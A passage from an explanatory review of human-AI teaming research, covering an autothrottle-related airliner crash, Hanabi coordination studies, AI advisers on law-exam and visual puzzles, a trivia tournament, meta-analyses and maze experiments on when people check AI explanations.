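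Throughout the approach, the pilots could add power by pushing two levers forward, but delay made this less likely to work because jet engines need time to build up power from idle. At 500 feet, the engines' low-pressure shafts were turning at 24% of their reference speed, when a normal approach called for about 56%. They had passed 90% by the time the aircraft hit the seawall. Besides misunderstanding the automation, each pilot thought the other was responsible for abandoning the landing.

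### Showing what the automation will do next

Sarter and Woods argue that a supervisor has to track what the automation is doing, why it is doing it and what it will do next. The word HOLD conveyed only the first, and only to a reader who already knew what it meant. A fuller message might have included the reason the autothrottle had released the levers, which was that the pilot had moved them, and a warning that it would not add thrust if the speed fell. The warning matters most because it directly contradicts the trainee's belief. Including it would resemble the proposal to build explanations around a person's likely misconception.

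More text might not have helped, though. The Board noted that pilots often fail to notice mode changes on their displays, especially unexpected ones, and this crew missed a word with a box around it. A longer message in the same place would have competed for the crew's attention with the runway, the radio and the checklist. Sarter and Woods recommend designing displays for the busiest situations and showing pilots their available options, including how to leave a mode, as well as which mode is active. They also warn against signalling a problem by removing something from the screen, because the pilots they studied were slow to react when guidance disappeared.

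The Board favoured an alert that depends on the phase of flight. Boeing had designed the existing low-speed warning to prevent stalls in cruise, where an aircraft has height to spare. Near the ground, a useful warning may have to account for speed, height and the time the engines need to respond. Such an alert would not explain the cause, but it would reach a pilot who was not looking at the mode display. With 20 seconds left, it is more useful for a crew to know that they need thrust than why they lack it. An explanation of HOLD would be more valuable in training or during a quiet part of the flight.

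The Board found that the autothrottle's wakeup feature, if it had been available, would probably have increased thrust about 20 seconds before impact and might have prevented the accident. Sumwalt wanted to recommend that Boeing redesign the feature, but the other members outvoted him three to one. They did recommend a review of how regulators had certified Boeing's automation, according to *'The human must be the boss'*, published by the American pilots' association AOPA. Boeing changed the feature anyway a few years later, and the autothrottle now wakes up in HOLD.

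### A misunderstanding with a findable cause

The trainee misunderstood the autothrottle because of how people had described it to him, what the simulator session had left out and how little the display showed. Two of Burrell's three sources of opacity, secrecy and the complexity of learned models, do not apply here, because the 777's logic was not secret and could be written as rules. The Board's report lists five events that end HOLD mode, including reaching the selected altitude, choosing a new mode and switching off both flight directors after disconnecting the autopilot, and a pilot could learn that list in a few minutes.

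The case shows that a system can be hard for its users to understand even when its makers understand it completely. It therefore cannot show that a better display would make a learned model understandable. Investigators could trace the crew's false belief to one exception in the logic, and Boeing could remove that exception, making part of what the trainee had believed about the aircraft true. The designers of a learned model may have no written rule to correct, so they cannot count on being able to change the model to match what its users already expect.

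## Hanabi: playing beside a teammate whose moves make no sense

People wrote the rules that the Boeing 777's autothrottle followed, but a program can also learn how to act by trial and error, which leaves its human partner with no manual to study. Researchers observe such partnerships in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players may not discuss what they are doing.

In the two-player version, the players share a deck of 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. They build one pile per colour in ascending order and score a point for each card they place, up to 25. Each player holds five cards facing outwards, so they see their partner's hand but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint, which identifies every card of one colour or one number in the partner's hand. Discarding a card or completing a pile returns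 a token. If a player plays a card out of order, the team loses one of its three lives, and the game ends when all three are gone.

### What a hint means

Suppose Ana and Ben have a red 1 on the table, and Ana sees that Ben's newest card is a red 2. She uses a token to tell him that the card is red. The hint does not include the number, but tokens are scarce, so Ben can reason that Ana probably would not have used one on a card he could not play yet. He plays it, correctly. The inference works because they share an expectation about why people give hints, which is part of their common ground. If Ben had guessed wrong, he could not have asked Ana what she meant.

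Programs usually learn Hanabi by self-play, playing a huge number of games with copies of themselves and keeping whatever raises the score. The copies develop conventions too, but these may not make sense to anyone else. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes one program that hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card". A separately trained partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

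Suppose the fifth colour is white. The partner's first card is a 1 that is no longer needed, its second is a blue 4 that can't be played yet, and its fourth is white. The first program hints "white" to get the partner to discard the 1, but the partner plays the blue 4 and loses a life. A person in the partner's place would probably look at the white card and wonder what was special about it.

Hu and colleagues use a game of ten levers to explain how such codes arise. Two strangers each choose a lever and win a point if they choose the same one. If the levers are identical, they match one time in ten. If one lever pays only 0.9 points, both should choose it, because it is the only one they can both single out. Strangers who pick at random from the other nine win 0.11 points on average. A program practising with a copy of itself has no reason to learn this, because the two settle on one of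 the better levers and win a full point every time. When one of them is paired with a program that settled on a different lever, they win nothing.

Colours in Hanabi are like the identical levers, because swapping them leaves the game unchanged. Hu and colleagues' training method, Other-Play, therefore shuffles the colour names separately for each player. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the average score of two strategies playing together, while Other-Play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all 120 ways φ of relabelling the five colours. A code in which white means "discard" fails in most of those games, so training removes it.

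| Training method | Average score with itself | Average score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Card prediction is an extra exercise in which the program predicts whether a card is playable or safe to discard. The programs' scores when playing with copies of themselves don't show how badly some of them do with unfamiliar partners. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reported the same problem with earlier learning programs, which scored barely above zero in mixed pairs.

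Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board-game club, who each played one game with an Other-Play program and one with a leading self-play program. They averaged 15.75 points with Other-Play and 9.15 with self-play. The self-play program had averaged 20.99 with separately trained versions of itself, so a program that plays well with other programs can still play poorly with people. For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average of 17 for pairs of people on one Hanabi website. That figure is rough, because online players often quit once a perfect score is no longer possible.

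### Learned and rule-based partners

Hu and colleagues reported only how well the teams played. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory also asked players what they thought of their partners. Each of 29 adults played three games with the Other-Play program and three with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules based on common human conventions. The players did not know which was which, and the order varied. The researchers expected Other-Play to score higher and players to prefer it.

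Scores with the two partners did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), though with so few players and uncontrolled decks, that does not prove the partners were equally good. But when players compared them directly, they favoured SmartBot on seven of eight questions, including which partner they preferred, trusted and understood, and which one understood them.

The exception was mental workload, on which players were split. Their comments suggest that Other-Play sometimes demanded little effort because they had given up on it. "I gave him information and he just throws it away," one complained after the program ignored several hints. Low reported cognitive load in a study may therefore also mean that people have stopped trying to follow their partner.

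Scoring well with a program did not necessarily make players prefer it. One player scored 70 points in three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, yet preferred SmartBot as strongly as the scale allowed. The 19 players who rated themselves as experienced judged Other-Play more harshly than the 10 novices did, but the groups did not differ significantly over SmartBot. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which stops working when a partner is unpredictable. Human players also commonly agree on conventions before a game and discuss misunderstandings afterwards, but in the experiment they could do neither with the program.

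### What people value in a partner

Comparing two programs once cannot show whether people dislike learned partners in general. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, tested eight programs on 241 people. Each person played four games with one program and four with another, and the researchers discarded the first game of each set. The teamwork rating for each partner was the sum of six answers about matters such as trust, predictability and understanding.

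The team's score correlated only weakly with that rating. The correlation was 0.20 when a program that moved at random was excluded, so the score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. The variety of a program's actions predicted the ratings somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.30, though Siu and colleagues doubt that this would hold for tasks in which people want a partner to do the same thing every time.

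Players also had a button for marking a partner's last move as questionable. Of the clicks that followed a played card, 43% came after the program played a card when its information was enough to show that the card would fail. Of the clicks that followed a discard, 13% came after it threw away a card when its information was enough to show that the card was playable. When the programs played one another, these moves made up about 1% of play or less for all but the random program. A few moves that look senseless may therefore do a lot of damage. Siu and colleagues estimate that increasing the rate of bad discards by one percentage point would lose a program nine points on a 35-point scale. This estimate calls for caution because only the random program made bad discards even that often.

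Programs trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings. The simplest of these acts only on the facts of the game, so it takes a hint that a card is red to mean only that the card is red. More advanced versions assume that their partner plays like the version one level below. People liked these programs even though they had taught themselves to play, so the trouble with earlier ones seems to have come more from their private conventions than from learning itself.

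Participants gave Other-Play and SmartBot similar teamwork ratings this time, whereas the 2021 players clearly preferred one over the other. The choice of participants may explain the difference. Most of the 2021 players considered themselves experienced, and the novices in that group had rated the two programs about equally.

Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) added a human partner to the comparison in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*. Each of the 94 students played two games with another person, two with a rule-based program and two with a learned program. They then rated how cooperative each partner had seemed, for instance whether it had made its goals clear. On a scale from 1 to 6, the human partners averaged 4.1, the rule-based program 3.7 and the learned program 2.4.

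Opacity may not explain all of the large gap between the two programs. The learned program had trained with the rule-based one as its only partner, and programs trained this way tend to make more mistakes with anyone else. The students also found out whether their partner was a person or a program before they filled in the ratings, which could have raised the human partners' scores. They rated their own contribution about the same with every partner (4.5 with a person, 4.7 with the rule-based program and 4.6 with the learned one), so when the teamwork seemed poor, they evidently did not blame their own lack of effort.

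### Explanations during play

Hanabi's rules don't let a program explain itself, so the evidence on explanation during joint work comes from other games. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) used Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and building things. A robot character collected and crafted materials while a person built a house from 89 pieces. The robot chose its actions with small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions that led to an action. The researchers had written the trees by hand, so a tree shown on the screen accurately explained the robot's choices.

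In the first experiment, 48 people watched recordings of the game that paused every two minutes for questions. They saw no explanation, a short status phrase about what the robot was doing, or the whole decision tree. Both explanations helped them understand the robot's decisions, but only the tree made them significantly better at predicting what it would do next, a form of forward simulation.

In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft had to build the house as quickly as possible while explanations appeared during the game. Paleja and colleagues classed 13 of them as novices and 17 as experts, based on how fast they had built the same house alone. Novices finished sooner with the status phrase than with no explanation, but the tree did not speed them up. Experts took longer with explanations, and longer still when the display showed both the robot's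 plan and its guesses about what they were doing.

The tree had helped people who only had to watch, but a builder has to stop building to read it. Paleja and colleagues suspect that experts could already guess what a cooperative robot would do, so reading the tree helped them little. The groups were small, and the researchers divided participants into novices and experts after looking at the building times. Still, the result fits the concern that longer cockpit messages would distract a busy crew.

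Both novices and experts rated the robot as more intelligent and a better teammate when they could see its tree, although it ran the same program in every condition. In Hanabi, people had disliked one partner even though they scored as well with it as with the other. Here the experts gave higher ratings to a display that slowed them down, so a designer who relied on ratings alone would have chosen the wrong display for them.

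People may also want explanations because a good move can look like a bad one. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) gave 66 people Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid until a red car can leave. A third worked alone. The others could have an AI make some of the moves, either by pressing a button or by setting a timer that brought it in after they had been idle for a while. Each puzzle came with a $3 budget, which shrank by one cent per second and five cents per AI move, and whatever remained counted towards the participant's pay.

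The AI used breadth-first search, which tries all positions one move away, then all those two moves away, and so on until it reaches a solution. This guarantees the shortest solution from the current position, so the AI never had a better move available. Even so, 8 of the 44 people who had help described some moves as random or pointless, or doubted that they were useful. One suspected that the AI "would choose incorrect moves on purpose".

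The shortest solutions to the two hardest puzzles took 49 and 55 moves, and someone who sees five of them may have no idea where they lead. When the AI stopped, the player had to carry on from a position partway through the AI's plan. One player asked for a commentary on the moves "so you can pick up where it left off". A faithful explanation might not have provided this. The search chose a move because it began a shortest solution, and giving that reason would have left out the plan, much as MYCIN's traces left out the strategy behind its questions.

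Luo and colleagues did not test any explanations, so the requests show only that some players wanted them. Reading them would also have cost a cent per second. Overall, people with help made fewer wasted moves but got no further with the puzzles than people without it.

### Handlers instead of explanations

The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood thinks that explanation is the wrong thing to insist on. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026), he points out that people work closely with dogs, even in war, without being able to inspect their reasoning. We also trust many people without being able to see into their minds. A dog handler learns through familiarity to get a feel for how the animal behaves and when it is likely to misbehave. Wood proposes that people who work with opaque AI in warfare or medicine should think of themselves as handlers too.

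Wood draws on research by Malle and Ullman, who divide trust into judgements of whether someone is capable, reliable, ethical and sincere. An opaque system that has worked in many different tests can earn trust in its capability and reliability. If it also holds back whenever a target is unclear, people might reasonably call it ethical. Sincerity is harder to judge, because a machine could be programmed to appear sincere. Wood thinks explanations could help someone who already knows the system well, but could also create false confidence and make a handler less likely to sense that something is wrong.

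Familiarity in this sense takes a lot of work. Handlers would start working with the system during its training, learn what data it trains on, watch its mistakes and try to trick or break it. In use, they would decide when to hold it back and be responsible for what it did. They would also help repair and retrain it. Trying to break the system could reveal weaknesses that routine use hides, which was also the point of Clancey's challenge to medical students.

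Wood makes an argument but reports no experiment, and the Hanabi studies can test that argument only indirectly. Scores in the 2021 experiment rose between the first set of games and the second, which suggests that people adapted, though perhaps only to the game and not to their partner. Three or four games with a partner are far too few to make anyone a handler. A program that always hints "white" to mean "discard your first card" is hard to understand at first, but a patient partner could learn the code by watching what follows each hint.

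That would work only if the machine behaved regularly enough for a person to learn its habits. Wood accepts this condition and holds that using a fundamentally unpredictable weapon would be impermissible. The machine must also act in situations similar to those in which the handler has seen it act, since Wood expects new environments to remain difficult for AI. Finally, the handler needs a warning sign that they can learn to notice before the machine makes a mistake. A handler can usually see when a dog is frightened, but corrupted training data may produce no visible change until the system fails. If many machines share software, they may all fail in the same way.

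Familiarity with a model, like an explanation of it, can go out of date when a supplier retrains the model. Wood's handlers would be present for the retraining, which is realistic for a military unit that trains its own systems. He compares buying a finished system to buying a trained dog and expecting it to obey. Marta only bought her software, so she never saw the mistakes it made in training and would have to learn about them when pipes burst.

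## Law-exam questions and visual puzzles: does an explanation improve the joint decision?

A Hanabi score covers a whole game, so it rarely shows whether a player was right to trust a partner on a particular move. Exam questions and puzzles each have one correct answer, so researchers who give people an AI adviser for these tasks can measure the agreement rate and error recovery directly, and compare them with and without an explanation.

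### An adviser no better than its user

By 2020, several experiments had found that people made more accurate decisions when an AI adviser explained its recommendations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) looked at eight of them and found that in each one the adviser alone did better than the person and adviser together. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help, but the adviser alone was right 87.0% of the time. When an adviser is that much more accurate than its users, an explanation can raise their accuracy just by persuading them to follow its advice.

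Bansal and colleagues therefore chose three tasks on which people and the adviser were about equally accurate. In two of them, people decided whether a review was positive or negative. One used 50 beer reviews and the other 50 book reviews, and the adviser was right on 84% of each set. The third task used 20 questions from a preparation book for the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which tests logical reasoning. The adviser answered 65% of these correctly, compared with 67% for people working alone in a pilot.

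About 100 online workers took part in each condition. One group worked alone, another saw the adviser's answer and its stated confidence, and the other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, either a program or one of the researchers highlighted words or phrases that supported the answer. For the LSAT questions, a researcher prepared arguments of up to two sentences, because the team found no program that could write reasonable ones. The review tasks paid extra for scoring above 90%, which nobody could do just by copying the adviser.

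Every group with an adviser scored higher than both people alone and the adviser alone. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the adviser alone 84%, and people who saw the adviser's answer and confidence 89%. People who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer scored 88%, which was not significantly different, and explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either.

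On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the adviser was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In the joint-accuracy formula, a rose and r fell, and the changes roughly cancelled out in the average. On the book reviews, however, the explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the adviser was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see those mistakes for themselves and learned to rely on the adviser less.

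They also tried to stop explanations from persuading people when the adviser was unsure. Their "adaptive" version explained only the recommended answer when the adviser's confidence was high, and added an explanation for its second choice when confidence was low. People then agreed less often with uncertain recommendations, as intended, but their final accuracy did not improve. Someone who doubts an LSAT answer still has to find the right one among the others. The adaptive version also gave no warning when the adviser was confident and wrong.

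Better explanations did not help much either. On the beer reviews, 53% of participants found the adaptive explanations useful when a researcher had chosen the highlights, and 38% did when the program had chosen them, but participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the two.

### Visual puzzles

Bansal and colleagues had to write explanations by hand, but language models can now write a fluent one for almost any answer. Cohen and colleagues tested such explanations in three studies. Two of these used RAVEN puzzles, in which one panel is missing from a grid of shapes and the solver picks which of eight panels completes the pattern.

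In the first study, participants answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the adviser's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy. Some of that added confidence may have come from considering the same puzzle for a third time, since the explanation always came last.

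The second study compared five groups of 20 people. One group worked alone and another saw only the adviser's answer. Each of the other three saw the answer with one addition, which was either a written explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the picture that most affected the answer, or the probability the model gave to each of the eight options. Everyone with an adviser saw ten of its answers, six right and four wrong.

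People who read explanations replaced 16.2% of the wrong answers with the right one, while people who saw probabilities replaced 37.5%. Each group had 20 people who each saw four wrong answers, so these percentages correspond to about 13 and 30 corrections out of 80. For an adviser that is right 60% of the time, the gap amounts to 8.5 percentage points of joint accuracy (0.4 × 21.3). But the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055), and no form of support significantly outperformed showing the answer alone.

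Besides the type of support, the groups differed in the AI model and the puzzles they saw. The explanation group saw answers and explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model. The heatmaps and probabilities came from DCNet, a neural network built for such puzzles. The answer-only group saw five answers from each model. Cohen and colleagues selected ten puzzles separately for each group to give every group the same mix of right and wrong answers. Claude's mistakes may have been harder to spot than DCNet's, or the explanation group's puzzles may have been harder to solve.

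The highest accuracy came from a rule that the researchers applied afterwards to the answers of the 20 people who had seen probabilities. They counted DCNet's answer where its most probable option led the next by more than 10 percentage points, and the person's answer everywhere else. They had set the threshold before looking at how people performed, which makes the result more credible, but they have not tested the rule on a new group. The rule also leaves people out of the cases where DCNet is confident, so nobody would catch its mistakes there.

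### Law-exam questions

In the third study, which used LSAT questions, the written explanations clearly helped. Four groups of 20 people saw an adviser's answers. One group saw only the answers, while the others also saw explanations written by ChatGPT-5, explanations written by a human expert, or probabilities supplied by ChatGPT-5. The adviser was right 60% of the time. People who read ChatGPT-5's explanations were right 72.5% of the time, and no other group did better than the adviser.

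Readers of these explanations adopted 89.2% of the correct answers and fixed 47.5% of the wrong ones, so the formula gives

A = 0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475 = 0.535 + 0.190 = 0.725

If 20 people answered ten questions each, these rates would mean that they accepted the adviser's answer in 107 of the 120 cases where it was right and corrected it in 38 of the 80 where it was wrong, for 145 right answers out of 200. Compared with the adviser alone, the readers gained 19 percentage points by correcting its mistakes and lost about 6.5 by rejecting its right answers. They still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes.

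The advantage over the other three groups was large. Cohen and colleagues report Cliff's delta values of 0.70 to 0.74. This measure compares every person in one group with every person in another, so these values mean that the explanation reader scored higher in far more pairs than the other person did. But the paper gives the same test statistic for accuracy and for error recovery, so one of the two may be a copying error.

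Nobody in this study worked alone, so it cannot establish complementary performance. Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from an earlier study by Bansal and colleagues, so that study's pilot offers a rough comparison. People in the pilot scored 67% unaided, below 72.5%, but they were different people with different incentives.

### Why the two tasks might differ

Cohen and colleagues think explanations work when they have the same form as the task. Someone solving a RAVEN puzzle has to keep a pattern of shapes in mind while translating the written explanation into shapes, which adds to their cognitive load. An LSAT argument is already in words, so an explanation can break it into steps that the reader only needs to check. That seems plausible, and checking may also take less effort when claim and evidence are both in writing.

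But the explanations also differed. For the puzzles, each one supported a single option. For the LSAT questions, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences on each of the four options, describing what the option stated and how it related to the argument. A reader who doubted the recommended answer could therefore compare it with the others, which fits Miller's finding that everyday explanations are contrastive. The comparison could also help the reader find the correct answer after rejecting a wrong one.

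The expert explanations were also in words but did not help as much, so language alone is a less convincing account of the benefit. For the wrong options, Bansal and colleagues had written explanations that argued for those options, so when the adviser was wrong, its user may have read a competent defence of the mistake. ChatGPT-5 had instead received instructions to assess every option. An experiment could test whether this difference matters by having one model write both kinds of text for the same questions.

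The probabilities also differed between the two tasks. DCNet calculated them from its output scores, and they were often spread over several options and followed its accuracy fairly closely. ChatGPT-5 stated a number for each option when asked, and it frequently put nearly all the probability on one option whether or not that option was right, so those numbers could not help people spot its mistakes. The studies therefore do not show that, in general, probabilities suit visual tasks and explanations suit verbal ones.

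Cohen and colleagues first released the paper in April 2026 as *The Persuasion Paradox*, their name for explanations that make people more confident without making them more accurate. The August revision replaced that phrase in the title with "Different Strategies for Different Tasks", and its abstract concludes that the best form of support depends on the task. The new title fits the evidence better, since a general paradox would be hard to reconcile with the LSAT study, where explanations produced the highest accuracy and the most corrections.

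### Making an explanation more persuasive

If explanations work partly by persuading people, a more persuasive one should make them follow the adviser more. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 people. Half predicted whether a student would pass a class, from facts such as study time and absences, and half predicted whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by the language model GPT-4o. Some saw only this, while others also read a neutral explanation, a persuasive one, or an extremely persuasive one that used exaggerated and manipulative language. The text appeared word by word to discourage skimming.

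Accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions (p = .44), although the researchers had expected it to fall as persuasion increased. People followed the prediction more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The extremely persuasive text did not increase reliance further. It seemed to put some people off, and people also took longer to decide after reading it. Adding a few plain sentences can evidently increase reliance even when they aren't meant to persuade.

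Marusich and colleagues then separated the correct predictions from the wrong ones. People who were given explanations followed the wrong predictions more often, and this increase was at least as large as the increase for correct predictions. The analysis was exploratory, but Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern for beer reviews and LSAT questions.

The flat accuracy figures don't rule out a small benefit. When the adviser is usually right, accepting more of its right and wrong answers equally should still raise accuracy a little. For example, if the adviser is right 70% of the time and people accept five percentage points more of both kinds of prediction, they gain 3.5 points on the correct ones and lose 1.5 on the wrong ones, for a net gain of two points. With 40 people in each combination of task and condition, and 20 decisions each, the experiment could easily have missed a change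 that small. The results do make a large benefit unlikely for this kind of task, where study time and absences leave the true answer uncertain and an explanation can only reinterpret that information.

### Trivia teams that chose when to listen

In all these experiments, the researchers decided when people saw the adviser's answer. At work, people often also choose whether to let a system act without yet knowing what it will do. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied both decisions in a trivia tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents, whose makers had entered them in an open competition. Each human team picked two agents as teammates for every game.

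In one part of the game, a moderator read out a question whose clues became easier, and any player could interrupt to answer. An agent could interrupt on its own unless its team had muted it. A wrong answer could cost points and bar the whole team from the question. One agent interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the agent.

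Gor and colleagues estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have without muting anyone. But compared with a strategy based on knowing every agent's answers in advance, 73% of muting decisions came too late and 18% came too early. The early ones came almost ten questions too soon on average, in a game of twenty. Teams thus either waited until an agent had lost them points or gave up on it after a bad start.

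In the other part, the people first agreed on an answer among themselves. They then saw an answer, a confidence score and an explanation from each of their two agents, and gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%. An agent picked at random was right 59.4% of the time, and always choosing the better agent with hindsight would have given 77.6%, so this was a clear case of complementary performance.

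The teams had some advantages that LSAT participants lacked. Expert writers had designed the questions so that people and agents would struggle with different ones, and players could compare two agents. Players could also combine what they read with what they knew. In 5.5% of cases, they reached the right answer even when neither they nor the agents had it at first.

A researcher who watched the recordings judged that agreement between agents was the players' most common reason for a revision, at 54.8% of decisions. Explanations were the reason in only 4.4%. Relying on agreement usually worked, but it could mislead the players. When one agent repeated the team's own wrong answer and the other gave the correct one, the team missed the correct answer 64.5% of the time. Confidence scores helped little, because decisions based on them were right only 52.3% of the time.

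Gor and colleagues also found that players were more convinced by explanations that quoted the question or used similar wording, but coherent reasoning and a grasp of the question were better signs that the answer was right. The use of specific evidence from the question was the only feature that ranked highly both for convincing players and for indicating a right answer. Players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations used such evidence. No team played without explanations, so we can't tell from the tournament how much explanations contributed to the 81.7%.

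When the agents disagreed, players picked the right one 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% later. This gives some support to Wood's idea that people can learn how an opaque system behaves by working with it, although these players also received answers, explanations and scores throughout.

### More than a hundred experiments together

Results from single experiments on explanations can differ because of the task, the adviser or the people. A meta-analysis combines many results to estimate an average and look for factors associated with better or worse outcomes. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by how much individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and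 0.8 large.

People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Explanations made almost no difference. These effects were 0.62 and −0.25 in experiments with explanations, and 0.65 and −0.21 in those without. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide a task.

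Relative skill mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One experiment in the set used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. On bird photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, below the AI's own score. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The trivia players were an exception to the average pattern, because they were less accurate than the agents but did better with them than the agents did alone.

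A newer meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026, *AutoAnalysis*) covers generative AI. AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of their work.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Results compared with people alone | 370 | 1,955 |
| Average difference from people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
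| Results compared with the better of the two | 370 | 171 |
| Average difference from the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

More capable AI has therefore not made complementary performance the norm, though few of the newer experiments measured the AI alone. But the result for explanations has changed, and experiments in which the AI gave one now show larger gains over people alone (p = .002). The paper reports no such association for gains over the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

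This need not contradict Bansal and colleagues, because explanations could have produced the gains over people alone by persuading people to follow the AI where it was more accurate than they were. The association could also have another cause, since experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in their tasks, participants or models. Or it could be due to chance, because the researchers tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests. Neither meta-analysis separates explanations that assess every option from those that defend one, a difference that might account for Cohen and colleagues' LSAT result.

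## Mazes and Java code: what it costs to check an explanation

Explanations may add so little on average because people often don't check them. Some researchers blame cognitive biases, such as the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue instead that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, mostly without noticing. In many earlier experiments, checking took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, an AI that estimates the calories in a photographed meal might list the calories in each ingredient, but a person checking the list has to estimate every ingredient themselves.

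### Accept, solve or check

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the choice in words, but a short calculation makes it easier to follow. Let V be the value of a right answer to the person, p the adviser's accuracy and h the person's accuracy when working alone. Solving the task takes effort s and checking the explanation takes effort c, both in the same units as V. To keep things simple, suppose that a check always reveals whether the adviser is right, and that a person who finds a mistake then solves the task alone. The options are worth

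- accept: V·p
- solve alone: V·h − s
- check: V·(p + (1 − p)·h) − c − (1 − p)·s

Checking is better than accepting when

c < (1 − p)·(V·h − s)

The last bracket is what the person gains by solving a task that the adviser got wrong, and 1 − p is how often the adviser is wrong.

Suppose a right answer in a large maze earns 50 cents and the adviser is right 80% of the time. A person working alone is right 85% of the time, but the effort feels like losing 20 cents. Tracing a highlighted path feels like losing 2 cents, and following written directions feels like losing 8. In a small maze, a person working alone is always right, and either solving the maze or tracing the path feels like losing 1 cent.

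| Maze and explanation | Accept (cents) | Solve alone (cents) | Check (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, no explanation | 40.0 | 22.5 | – |
| Large, highlighted path | 40.0 | 22.5 | 42.5 |
| Large, written directions | 40.0 | 22.5 | 36.5 |
| Small, highlighted path | 40.0 | 49.0 | 48.8 |

Without an explanation, the person can check the AI's answer only by solving the maze, so they accept it. Checking is the best option when the path is highlighted, but written directions aren't worth the effort of following. In the small maze, the person has little reason to use the highlighted path.

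The same inequality implies that people have less reason to check a more accurate adviser. In the large maze, a check is worth up to 4.5 cents of effort when the adviser is right 80% of the time, but only about 0.2 cents when it is right 99% of the time. At 99%, a right answer would have to be worth about $2.59 to justify the 2 cents of effort it takes to trace the path.

### The maze experiments

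Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to find which of a maze's four possible exits connected to the start. The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. The researchers simulated an adviser that was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in a pilot. Its explanation was a path to the recommended exit. When the adviser was wrong, the path went through a wall.

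In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants saw the path highlighted on the maze, and the others saw only the adviser's recommended exit. The path made no difference to overreliance in the small mazes, as the researchers had predicted, or in the medium mazes, where they had expected it to help. In the large mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers and found the right exit more often.

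The second experiment replaced the highlighted path with a list of directions such as "left, up, right". In medium and large mazes, people accepted more wrong answers with the list than with the highlighted path, and the list was no better than no explanation. Both explanations described the same route, so the difference must have come from how hard they were to follow.

Next, the researchers made mistakes more obvious by turning the path blue once it had crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. This version is useful as a limiting case but is not a realistic design, because an adviser that could detect its own illegal move would not have recommended that exit.

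In the fourth experiment's large mazes, 114 people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents than when it earned them 1 cent. Participants in the first experiment received a flat $4, so they had no financial reason to check, yet the path still helped them. V must therefore include motives other than money, such as wanting to be right or enjoying mazes, which a few participants mentioned. Without a way to measure those motives, the account can predict whether a change will make people check more, but not how many will check.

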